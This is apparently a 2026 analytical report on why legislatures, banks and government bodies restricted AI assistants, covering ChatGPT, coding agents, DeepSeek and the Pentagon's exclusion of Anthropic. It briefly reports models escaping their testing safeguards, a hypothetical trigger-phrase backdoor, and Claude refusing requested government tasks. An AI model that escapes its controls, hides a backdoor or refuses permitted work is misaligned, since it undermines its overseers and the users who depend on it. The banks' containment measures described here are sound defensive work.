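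The restriction left third-party apps mostly unaffected, as Digital Watch's *AI features disabled on MEP tablets amid European Parliament security concerns* noted. A member could presumably still paste a confidential draft into a chatbot's app, which would also send it off the device. One possible reason for the difference is that people who paste text into a chatbot know they are sharing it, whereas someone who taps a button to summarise an email may assume that the tablet does the work. This would fit Parliament's suggestion that members review the AI settings on their own devices, turn off features they didn't need and limit what apps could access.

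Parliament declined to tell POLITICO which features it had disabled. The rule also applied to a type of feature, not a particular supplier, so an outsider can learn almost nothing from it about any single product.

Of all these decisions, Parliament's comes closest to a ban pending more information. Parliament had stated the question it wanted answered and begun a review, and the ban was due to end when the IT department finished its assessment, according to Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears*. Since then, Parliament does not seem to have published a result or announced the features' return. Part of the difficulty may be that the features keep changing, as the support desk pointed out, so an assessment could soon be out of date. If the review has lapsed, the original reason no longer supports the ban.

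### Where data go, and how the models behave

The House and the European Parliament both objected to where data might be sent, and the Senate mainly cited where data would be kept when it approved Copilot Chat. In the published passages, none of the three complained that an assistant had given false answers, followed an attacker's instructions or acted against its user's wishes.

The rules for using approved tools do address worries about output. The House forbids staff to make deepfakes with AI, use it for personnel decisions or let it finalise legislation. Copilot, as supplied to the House, also refuses to criticise parties or politicians. But the rules leave a lot to individual offices. In summer 2026 Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office filed an amendment summary that still contained the words "Claude responded". An aide had pasted in the chatbot's reply, which was embarrassing but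 broke no House rule.

The Congressional Research Service, which writes research and bill summaries for Congress, has tested AI on bill summaries. Its director told a House panel in June 2026 that less than 3% of the results met the service's standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). The service was asking for $1.6 million at the time, partly to obtain a specialised model. Its standards are very strict. Wilson had told Congress in March that the service would not accept a single invented fact or bad citation, and she argued that no AI system could meet that threshold. Some of the rejected summaries may therefore still have been useful. The figure is a reason to check an assistant's summaries before publishing them, but it doesn't show whether the assistant leaks data.

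## Why banks restricted chatbots in 2023 and AI agents in 2026

Large banks began restricting ChatGPT in February 2023, about a year before the House banned Copilot. At least two of them, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, later gave employees AI assistants that run partly on OpenAI's technology. In 2026 banks imposed a second set of restrictions, mostly on AI agents and mostly for different reasons.

### The restrictions of February 2023

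JPMorgan's restriction was the first that the press learned of. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan reins in workers' use of ChatGPT* (2023) relied on one unnamed person, who said that the rule applied to employees across the firm, that no specific incident had triggered it, and that it reflected the bank's normal controls on third-party software.

Within about a week, journalists had reported restrictions at five more banks. Retail Banker International collected the details:

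- Citigroup and Goldman Sachs restricted ChatGPT through an automatic block on third-party software.
- Bank of America put it on a list of unapproved apps that also included WhatsApp, and told staff that new technology needed a review before they used it.
- Deutsche Bank forbade staff to use it and disabled their access.
- Wells Fargo told Forbes that it was limiting use as part of its third-party controls, while considering "safe and effective ways" to use chatbots.

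In these accounts, no bank complained of a leak or of a fault in ChatGPT.

### The duties behind the restrictions

A banker who pasted a client's plan to buy Fabrikam into the free version of ChatGPT that month would have made the bank rely on a supplier it had not examined. Regulators expect banks to check outside suppliers before using them, and still hold the bank responsible if a supplier fails. The check usually covers the supplier's security, subcontractors, data storage locations and contract terms. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only in November 2022, so few banks could have finished such a review by February.

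The banker would also have broken a promise to the client. News of a takeover can move share prices, so banks limit access to such plans even among their own staff. When a banker used a personal account, the bank also had no contract protecting the text.

Chatbots also created a record-keeping problem. US securities firms must keep copies of their business communications for regulators to inspect, and a chat in a banker's personal account never reaches the bank's archive. In 2021 and 2022, regulators imposed more than $2 billion in penalties on a dozen banks whose staff had used private messaging services without permission, as Bloomberg noted. Bank of America's decision to list ChatGPT alongside WhatsApp suggests it saw the chatbot partly as another unrecorded channel.

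None of these duties depends on how well ChatGPT works. A filter that blocks every program a bank hasn't reviewed blocks safe and unsafe ones alike, so a city council had no reason to change its opinion of ChatGPT, however many banks used one.

### Whether the banks copied each other

News reports that six banks had restricted ChatGPT came out within about a week. Imitation may partly explain the timing, but the restrictions may also be older than the reports. An automatic filter could have blocked ChatGPT weeks before anyone outside the bank asked about it. Once the JPMorgan story was out, reporters had an obvious reason to ask other banks whether they had restricted it too.

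The banks also had similar duties and had all seen the recent fines, so they could have reached the same decision separately. That explanation is closer to DiMaggio and Powell's coercive pressure than to an informational cascade. But Deutsche Bank and Bank of America seem to have acted against ChatGPT in particular, so imitation is more plausible for them than for the two banks with automatic blocks.

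Little evidence suggests that the banks had private information about the product. If the unnamed source was right, no incident triggered JPMorgan's restriction. The bank also gave up little by imposing it, because hardly any work could have depended on a chatbot less than three months old.

### The banks build their own assistants

About eighteen months after restricting ChatGPT, JPMorgan introduced LLM Suite, an assistant for tasks such as writing reports and emails. It uses technology from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The bank had already given it to 60,000 employees, according to OODA Loop's *Why companies including JPMorgan and Walmart are opting for internal gen AI*.

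Goldman took longer, testing its own assistant for over a year with more than 10,000 employees, nearly a quarter of its workforce (Fortune, 2025). In June 2025 it offered the assistant to the whole firm for coding, translation and summarising complex documents. The assistant combines models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

An in-house assistant makes the duties described earlier easier to meet. The bank can negotiate a contract with the model's supplier, record each chat and decide which data the assistant may receive. The two banks evidently accepted OpenAI's technology once they controlled how staff accessed it. But like the House, they approved a different product from the one they had restricted, and staff may still be unable to open the public ChatGPT website at work.

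The way these restrictions ended is also evidence against a cascade, because a cascade should have broken easily. Goldman's staff waited more than two years for a firm-wide assistant, and each bank acted when its own project was ready, which ordinary procedure explains better. Fear of falling behind rivals may have sped up the projects, but neither bank has said so.

### Claude in Hong Kong

In April 2026, Goldman Sachs bankers in Hong Kong lost access to Claude, which they had used through the bank's internal AI platform. A source with direct knowledge confirmed the removal to Reuters (*Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from Anthropic AI use, FT reports*, 2026). According to the Financial Times, Goldman had consulted Anthropic, interpreted their contract strictly, and concluded that staff in Hong Kong should not use any Anthropic product.

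JPMorgan similarly removed Claude in June from the approved models for its Hong Kong staff. Stanciuc (2026), in *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff*, cites the Financial Times as reporting that the reason was the wording of Anthropic's usage terms in the bank's licence. Staff elsewhere could still use Claude.

Anthropic's public statements support this explanation. Its spokesperson told the Financial Times that Claude had never been officially "supported" in Hong Kong, Reuters reported. Later, in early August, the cryptocurrency exchange OKX cut off Claude for its Hong Kong staff after a suspension of its company account that has since ended, according to *加密貨幣交易所OKX禁駐港員工使用Claude*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 that cites Bloomberg. The report also quotes OKX as admitting that some staff's access might not have fully complied with Anthropic's regional policy.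 Asked about the case, Anthropic pointed to that policy, which does not allow the use of Claude in Hong Kong or mainland China.

The OKX case came too late to have influenced either bank, but it shows that a bank that ignored the terms in one city risked losing Claude for its engineers everywhere. Anthropic has also been enforcing the policy more strictly since reports that Chinese companies were getting round it through overseas subsidiaries and cloud services, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*.

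Anthropic's regional terms were very probably the cause of the removal, because they explain why JPMorgan removed only Claude, and only in Hong Kong. Reuters' *Goldman cuts access to Anthropic's Claude for Hong Kong bankers, source says* connected the removal with banks' growing worries about data security and cyber risks, but such worries don't explain either limit.

It is less clear why the banks acted in spring 2026 if Anthropic had never supported Claude in the city. Stanciuc mentions the tightening US position on advanced AI and China as background. Goldman's decision may also have prompted JPMorgan to reread its own licence, which would be a kind of imitation, although JPMorgan still had to interpret its own contract. Whatever the reason for the timing, the city council can ignore both blocks when it judges Claude's security. A good security test result wouldn't lift the blocks, because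 Anthropic would have to change its terms or the banks would have to change their interpretation.

### Outside agents in customer accounts

By October 2026, banks were also dealing with other people's agents. A customer might give an agent their login details and ask it to pay a bill or move some savings. The bank then sees a correct password but can't easily tell whether the customer asked for a particular payment.

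Daly's *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley had restricted or completely blocked outside agents because of this difficulty. According to 商傳媒's *高盛收緊AI工具使用規範 金融業 AI 運用趨謹慎* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign press reports, Citigroup bars outside agents from logging in to accounts or making trades, and Bank of America is limiting agents' access to customers' deposits while it works out agreements on who is liable for payments that an AI authorises. The summary adds that Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, warned of "rogue agents" in October and said that the bank did not allow outside agents internally.

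The restrictions on customer accounts are not institutional bans as defined here, because they apply to customers' software and not to the bank's staff. But they are the best case in the banking record for private information, since banks can see activity in their own accounts that nobody else can. According to Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity*, banks had detected agents entering customers' accounts, and some of the agents had attempted transactions. Banks also have a commercial reason to keep customers in their own apps, so security may not be their only motive.

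Banks lack proof that a customer has authorized an agent to act, which is as much a gap in identity systems as a fault in any agent. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, told Daly that blocking agents was the right decision until such proof exists. In the system he describes, a customer would use a verified digital identity to sign a statement of what the agent may do, within set limits. The agent would show this statement to the bank, which could verify it and later audit the agent's actions.

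Shikiar has a stake in this solution because the FIDO Alliance develops authentication standards. The solution addresses the banks' stated problem, but it may take a while to arrive. The European Union has told its members to issue digital identity wallets by the end of 2026, and banks are due to accept them by 2027, but the European Commission doubts that every country will be on time. The US government has left the matter to the states, and Daly names only six that offer driving licences on a phone. A signed permission also would not protect a customer whose agent obeyed an injected instruction within the permitted limits.

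### Goldman's coding agents

Goldman's other restriction of 2026 is more informative to outsiders, because the bank withdrew tools that staff had come to rely on. For months it had let bankers and traders use Claude Code and the AI tools of GitHub, Microsoft's platform for storing and sharing code. Bloomberg saw internal guidance, updated in October, that largely limits these tools to engineers and "strats", who combine trading, quantitative research and software engineering.

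Traders had used the tools to monitor clients' trades, simulate changes in markets and positions, and produce text and graphics, according to 凤凰网's *高盛收紧Claude Code等AI编程工具权限，部分交易员不满* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's story. Some were unhappy to lose them. As recently as July, Marco Argenti, the bank's chief information officer, had described how non-technical staff could develop a solution with AI and hand it to engineers to finish.

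Goldman spokesperson Nick Carcaterra said that the bank runs trials of AI tools in different departments and weighs factors including productivity and risk management before deciding who should have the tools in the long term. On this account, Goldman allowed the tools while it gathered information, then withdrew them from some users. That can be a sensible order if withdrawal causes little disruption, but the affected teams have no in-house replacement for now and their work has slowed again, according to KIberblick's *Goldman Sachs* (2026).

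KIberblick, a German trade publication, calls Goldman's reasons thin and thinks the real problem is more likely to be rules and training. Goldman has not published the results of its trials, so its reasons can only be guessed. One possibility is code quality, since an engineer is more likely than a trader who can't read code to notice that a program miscalculates a position. Another is cost, since suppliers often charge for coding agents by the amount of text they process. JPMorgan's management also had second thoughts about heavy use, and said on its July earnings call that it was advising workers to think twice about their AI usage, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Wants Employees to Go Easy on AI Usage* (2026).

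A low opinion of Anthropic is a less likely reason. Goldman kept Claude Code for its engineers, who number about 12,000 according to 商傳媒, and restricted a Microsoft product in the same guidance. It was also weeks away from taking Anthropic public, as State of AI pointed out, so it had a commercial reason to avoid embarrassing the company. Restricting the tools anyway suggests that Goldman was concerned about who was using them.

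The evidence here is better than for most bank restrictions because a news organisation saw the document and a named spokesperson responded. But nearly all later articles retell the same Bloomberg story, so they add little confirmation.

### Other banks with similar tools

Other banks have decided differently about AI coding tools. The table draws on PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026). "Vibe coding" means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI write it.

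| Bank | Arrangement | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Claude Code and GitHub's AI tools largely for engineers and strats | Who may use the tools |
| BNY | More than 400 AI-enabled solutions on Eliza, its internal platform | Where staff build and run programs |
| MUFG | An in-house alternative to Claude Code | Who makes the tool |
| Deutsche Bank | Coding assistants for more than 15,000 developers | Who answers for the code |

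Goldman and Deutsche Bank have similar policies. Both give coding tools to professional software developers, and Deutsche Bank holds its developers responsible for any code they submit, whether or not an AI wrote it. Goldman differs more from BNY, which lets staff of all kinds build with AI as long as they use its platform.

The comparison suggests that the banks differ in how they supervise what their staff build. A bank may be able to let traders write their own programs if it has a platform that checks and records every one, and may otherwise need to rely on engineers. It is unclear whether Goldman lacks such a platform for this purpose, and MUFG may have built its own tool for reasons unrelated to safety.

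The available figures don't show which bank is right. BNY's 400 solutions show how much its staff have built, but not how often the programs went wrong. Comparing the two policies would require the number of errors and security problems per program at each bank, which neither has published. Until those numbers are available, a council could reasonably copy either policy, though the Goldman case is a reason not to give coding agents to office staff when nobody checks the results.

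The disagreement is also evidence that banks aren't simply copying each other. Goldman is one of the most closely watched banks in the world, yet PYMNTS found that these three banks had different arrangements. Goldman's guidance dates only from October, though, so it may take a few more months to see whether others follow it.

### Limits on the banks' own agents

In November 2026 several large and mid-sized US banks were tightening controls on AI agents they had built themselves. They were reacting to incidents at technology firms in which experimental OpenAI models escaped their testing safeguards and gained access to other organisations' systems. Several banks had set up internal teams in response to examine their own systems, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026).

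Most of the new measures assume that an agent may misbehave and try to limit the damage:

- Banks are separating agents from critical systems and improving their ability to spot and stop harmful activity.
- They are restricting the credentials that agents receive, and managing agents' access through the systems that already control access for other users.
- They are keeping test environments apart from the systems that run daily operations.
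- They are limiting how long an agent can keep working and putting passwords and records out of its reach.
- They are making backup plans, so that operations can continue if they have to shut an agent down.

Reuters does not name the banks or its sources. Four sources described limits on access in general, but only one described the running-time limits, password protection and backup plans. The report is therefore good evidence that some banks have changed their controls, but weak evidence of how common any one measure is. One source also said that the incidents had discouraged banks from adopting the latest models.

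These banks were responding to public information about other firms' systems, so outsiders can learn little from their reaction that they couldn't learn from the incidents. The kind of restriction the banks chose is more informative. In 2023 banks mostly kept staff from using ChatGPT at all, but in November 2026 they kept their agents and reduced what the agents could access. By then they had more to lose from a complete ban, and they could set narrower limits because they controlled the software.

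Such limits need regular checks. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, told Daly that auditors must test an agent's whole sequence of actions, including unexpected ones, not just individual steps. He also recommends a new assessment, scaled to the risk, when a company updates the agent's model, connects a new tool, changes the agent's instructions or broadens its task. For a bank that always wants the newest model, that could mean several assessments a year for each agent.

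## What military and government bans on particular suppliers show

The US government has used the same 2018 law to bar the Chinese company DeepSeek from civilian agencies and the American company Anthropic from military systems. In both cases, the supplier's identity mattered more than in most of the bans by legislatures and banks. An earlier ban by the US Space Force applied to every supplier.

### The Space Force's pause

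In a September 2023 memo, the Space Force told its staff not to use web-based generative AI on government computers without approval from its technology office. Bloomberg reported that Lisa Costa, then the force's chief technology and innovation officer, issued the memo and cited the risk of data aggregation, in which facts that are harmless separately could reveal a secret when combined. For example, if one officer asks a chatbot about a satellite's fuel and another asks about a launch date, the supplier holds both questions.

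Costa expected the technology to transform the force's work and promised more guidance within a month, so the pause looks like a ban meant to last only until the force had more information. The pause affected tools meant for government as well as public ones. At least 500 people had been using Ask Sage, a platform built for government users, according to its founder, Nicolas Chaillan.

The military then gradually supplied its own approved tools. In June 2024 the Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, released NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot on the military's unclassified network. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a department-wide platform, with Google's Gemini. By February 2026 the Pentagon had announced that it would add OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July, with more models planned, according to Nextgov/FCW's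 *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users* (2026).

Like the House and the banks, the military later allowed different products from the ones it had blocked. Its staff got chatbots on a platform the Pentagon controls, so Costa's objection to public websites may still apply.

### The order against DeepSeek

People can use DeepSeek's models through the company's app or website, which run them on DeepSeek's servers. They can also download a model and run a copy on their own machines, and other firms build products on such copies.

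In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they had. It published the order in October. The order also covers other companies' products and services "developed using DeepSeek implementations", but agencies may request exceptions, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026).

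Contractors and subcontractors that serve the agencies must also comply (Woollacott 2026, *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*). Under orders of this kind, a contractor may not supply the banned product to the government or use it in performing a government contract (PilieroMazza, *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*). The contractor could presumably still use DeepSeek for unrelated customers.

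The legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under the Act, a group of federal officials reviews public and non-public information about a supplier and recommends whether to exclude it. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence agencies, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025).

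This division probably explains why DHS's order left out national security systems, which hold some of the government's most sensitive data. The omission more likely means that another department is responsible for those systems than that DHS considers DeepSeek safe there.

### Which reasons support which part of the DeepSeek ban

DHS objected mainly to DeepSeek's servers being in China, where the government has broad legal authority to access companies' infrastructure. DeepSeek collects personal details when people create accounts, and staff may type sensitive information into their requests. DHS wrote that China could turn this material into "actionable intelligence", alone or combined with public data. The Space Force had a similar worry about aggregation, but DHS had a particular foreign government in mind.

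The department's second reason was that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", according to Reuters' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026). The two reasons apply to different parts of the ban.

| What the order covers | Could data reach China? | Could a flaw in the model do harm? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app and website | Yes, with every request | Yes |
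| Another firm's product that sends requests to DeepSeek's servers | Yes | Yes |
| A copy of the model on an agency's own machines | Only if the surrounding software sends data out | Yes |
| Software written with DeepSeek's help | Only what the developer typed in | Only if reviewers miss bad code |

Whether the order covers the last row is less certain. Woollacott interprets it as covering any technology built with help from DeepSeek's models, but "developed using DeepSeek implementations" could also mean only products that contain such an implementation.

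The location of the servers fully justifies a ban on the hosted service, at least for sensitive data. It gives little support to a ban on local copies, so that ban depends mostly on the second reason. In the published passages, DHS wrote that the models may contain malware but did not claim that anyone had found any. Woollacott mentions research that found several critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app, but an agency that runs the model on its own machines doesn't need the app.

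The second reason still deserves some weight. A developer could train a model to behave well in tests but write insecure code when its input contains a certain phrase, and nobody can rule this out by inspecting the model's billions of numbers. The same is true of American models, so singling out DeepSeek requires a reason to suspect it in particular. Chinese law may be one if the government could order the company to plant such behaviour. DHS may also have seen non-public evidence. An outsider without that evidence can learn more about local copies from government tests of DeepSeek's models than from the order.

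The wide ban is also practical, because an agency may be unable to tell which of its suppliers' products run a local copy and which send requests to China. Banning both is simpler, and agencies lose little because they have plenty of other models. The ban on local copies could therefore make sense for DHS even if the copies are safe.

The US Navy, the Department of Commerce, and states including New York, Tennessee and Virginia had already banned DeepSeek from government devices, according to Reuters. Australia and Taiwan did the same for their government bodies in early 2025. Virginia's order of February 2025 also covered state networks and contractors (Governor of Virginia's *EO 46*). It combined the same two kinds of reason as the DHS order. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek* lists possible access by the Chinese government, unencrypted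 transmission of data, a failure to block harmful requests, and vulnerability to jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Unencrypted transmission is a fault of the hosted service, while the last two could affect a local copy. Bills in Georgia and Kansas would also have barred other Chinese models, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), so their sponsors were evidently concerned about the country as well as the product.

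Most of these bans rest partly on the same fact about Chinese law, so a city council shouldn't count each ban as separate evidence. The council can decide for itself how much that fact matters. It matters little if staff use the assistant on a press release the council is about to publish, but a great deal if they use it on residents' files.

### The dispute over Claude's military uses

Anthropic's exclusion began as a disagreement over a contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a security risk when it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance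 after 18 months of vetting, or in July 2025, when it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses", and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

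Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally issued the supply-chain risk designation, which restricts the purchase or use of a supplier's products on the finding that they could endanger government systems. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

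The Pentagon's technical case came from a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had also been negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if the company thought someone had crossed its limits. He also objected to Anthropic's public criticism, and to an Anthropic executive's questions about the use of Claude in a military operation. In a later statement to the court, he recalled being told that the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception to a limit.

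If a commander needs a supplier's permission for a lawful act, the supplier has some control over the operation, even if it means well. A military understandably wants to avoid this.

Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. It said the limits were purely contractual. Once the Pentagon had installed a model, Anthropic could not see requests to it, alter it or shut it down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

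### The August ruling

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with an installed model. The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings people can't readily check.

The government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it, and that the government had offered no evidence that these tests would miss sabotage. The only remaining factor specific to Anthropic was "trust".

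Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation did not meet the terms of section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces. That section concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage.

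The government's conduct supported her view. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Officials later discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos. They probably would not have done either if they had expected sabotage.

Lin wrote that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes and may lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. But she rejected the much wider punishment and the reasons for it.

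The ruling is useful evidence about Claude because the government had a strong motive to show the court any security fault it knew of, and it showed none. But the ruling doesn't prove that Claude has no such faults. Lin did not test Claude, and her account of how it works on military systems relied largely on statements by Anthropic's executives, which the government did not rebut.

### The September ruling

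A month later, the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals upheld a second designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas traced the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal to relax its contract terms. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national security risk.

The majority considered risks beyond sabotage. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

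Refusals are a weakness in a product if the buyer needs the refused task done. They are also easier to measure than a supplier's loyalty, because the buyer can give the model realistic tasks and count the refusals. In the one case Lin described in detail, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version of Claude rather than the version for national security work. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

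The majority disagreed with Lin about motive. It found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon thought essential, not because of the company's opinions on regulating AI. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object. The majority left it to the President and the Secretary of War to balance the risks, so its ruling that the Pentagon's judgement was legally permissible does not show that Claude is insecure.

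Judge Karen Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic fell within the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, also objects to the majority's reading. It argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the reading widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

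### How the two rulings fit together

Both rulings can stand because Hegseth used two laws. Lin considered section 3252, while the appeals court considered section 4713 of the code on public contracts, which is part of the 2018 Act that DHS used against DeepSeek. The two laws have different court review procedures, so Anthropic had to sue in two places, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains.

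| Measure | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | Lin blocked it |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Lin blocked it |
| Designation under section 3252 | Lin struck it down |
| Designation under section 4713 | The appeals court upheld it, so it remains in force |

The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and bar its contractors from using it in their work on those systems. Civilian agencies are free to use Claude.

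The rulings differ partly because the laws are worded differently. Section 3252 refers to an adversary, whereas section 4713 refers to "any person" who might manipulate a product, so under section 4713 the government doesn't have to show that the supplier is an enemy. But both courts also considered whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic and whether it had treated the company fairly, and they reached opposite conclusions about largely the same events.

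Some of the limits on contractors are still unclear. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the government told Lin the section 3252 designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers. Lin struck down that designation, so contractors can't be sure the assurance applies to the one that survives.

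Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it would probably rehear the case.

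### Security, jurisdiction and control

Suppose each of these products had passed every possible security test. The Space Force could have approved the chatbots, since it was waiting for that kind of information. DHS would have lost its stated reason for banning local copies of DeepSeek, but it would still have had good reason to ban the hosted service, because even a perfectly secure server in China is subject to Chinese law. The Pentagon would still have excluded Claude, which it had already vetted, because it wanted different contract terms.

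The Pentagon gave up a tool it valued. Hegseth had told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". Giving up a valued tool usually suggests a good reason, but not necessarily a security one. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the Pentagon had few complaints about Claude's ability, but it doubted Anthropic's benevolence and rejected the principles the company insisted on. Anthropic kept to its published terms under heavy pressure, which another customer might count in its favour.

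A city council has no autonomous weapons, so the designation should hardly change its opinion of Claude's security. Depending on Claude could still be risky. After Trump's announcement, the federal personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and several other agencies cut off access within a week. A council that relies on federal systems or on a military contractor's software could lose an assistant just as suddenly over a dispute it has no part in. The council would be wise to have a second supplier ready, even if it trusts the first.

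## What surveys and natural experiments show about the effects of a ban

The public knows a lot about the bans at the House, the large banks and the Pentagon because reporters follow them closely, but these institutions may be unusual. Surveys cover more ordinary organisations. Surveys and a month in 2023 when Italians lost access to ChatGPT also provide evidence on how many people keep using a banned assistant and how much work is lost, both of which affect whether a ban is worthwhile.

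### How common bans are

Cisco's *More than 1 in 4 Organizations Banned Use of GenAI* (January 2024) reported that 27% of organisations had banned generative AI, at least temporarily. The figure comes from an annual privacy survey of more than 2,600 security professionals in 12 countries. Cisco, which sells networking and security equipment, ran the survey double-blind, so the respondents did not know who was asking.

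GovTech Review's *One-quarter of organisations banning GenAI use over privacy and data security risks* reports that a quarter of organisations had banned the tools "altogether for the time being". That description covers both organisations that had rejected AI for good and those whose review was due to finish the next month. Partial bans were more common: 63% of organisations limited what data staff could enter, and 61% limited which tools they could use. The main worries were harm to the organisation's legal and intellectual property rights (69%) and disclosure of information to the public or competitors (68%), though these figures don't show how often either happened.

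Some surveys give much higher figures because they also count organisations that are only thinking about a ban. In August 2023 BlackBerry, which sells security software, reported that 75% of organisations were "implementing or considering" bans on ChatGPT and similar tools. Many of those organisations may never have banned the tools, so the figure doesn't contradict Cisco's.

Both surveys describe 2023, before the House, JPMorgan or Goldman Sachs had given assistants to all their staff, so neither figure is a good guide to how common bans are in 2026. Cisco (2026) questioned over 5,200 professionals in 12 markets for the latest edition of its survey and summed up the results as AI ambition "outpacing readiness".

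Bans no longer seem to be a main reason why some programmers don't use AI. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (Giray, Demirörs and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 204 software practitioners in 38 countries between May and November 2025. A fifth did not use generative AI, mainly because they lacked the skills or time, saw no need for it, or thought the tools immature. The respondents were not a random sample. The result also may not hold for other office staff, because institutions that restrict coding tools, such as Goldman, often still let programmers use them.

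A ban on one product can still be almost universal. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq et al., 2026) draws on interviews with 32 managers and specialists at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations. DeepSeek was the only AI system that all 27 had blocked. They did so following government advice, so the 27 blocks reflect a single judgement.

### Whether staff obey

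In 2025 the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG published a global study of about 48,000 people. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites its findings that 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. Among employees who regularly used AI for work, 70% relied on free public tools and 42% on tools from their employer.

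Hiding AI use is different from breaking a rule, since someone can ignore a policy openly or conceal use that the policy allows. In a 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. Some of them may simply have feared looking lazy or easy to replace.

These self-reports cannot show that bans cause hidden use. A ban may lead people to hide what they once did openly, but an organisation may also impose a ban because its staff were already using AI carelessly. A new ban also makes rule-breakers of people who simply keep using AI as they did before. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to question the same people before and after a ban, or compare organisations that differed only in whether they had one.

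In *Chat First, Worry Later*, Nirschl, Glas and colleagues (2026) asked 224 Europeans who used ChatGPT at work about their workplace's rules. They recruited respondents by email and through a site that pays research participants, and apparently ran the survey in early 2024. Of the respondents, 121 (54%) said that their organisation had no policy on generative AI or that they knew of none. The other 103 mostly described limits on use. For example, 47 had to remove identifying details from what they entered, 43 could not enter personal information, and 33 worked where only certain departments or users could use the tools.

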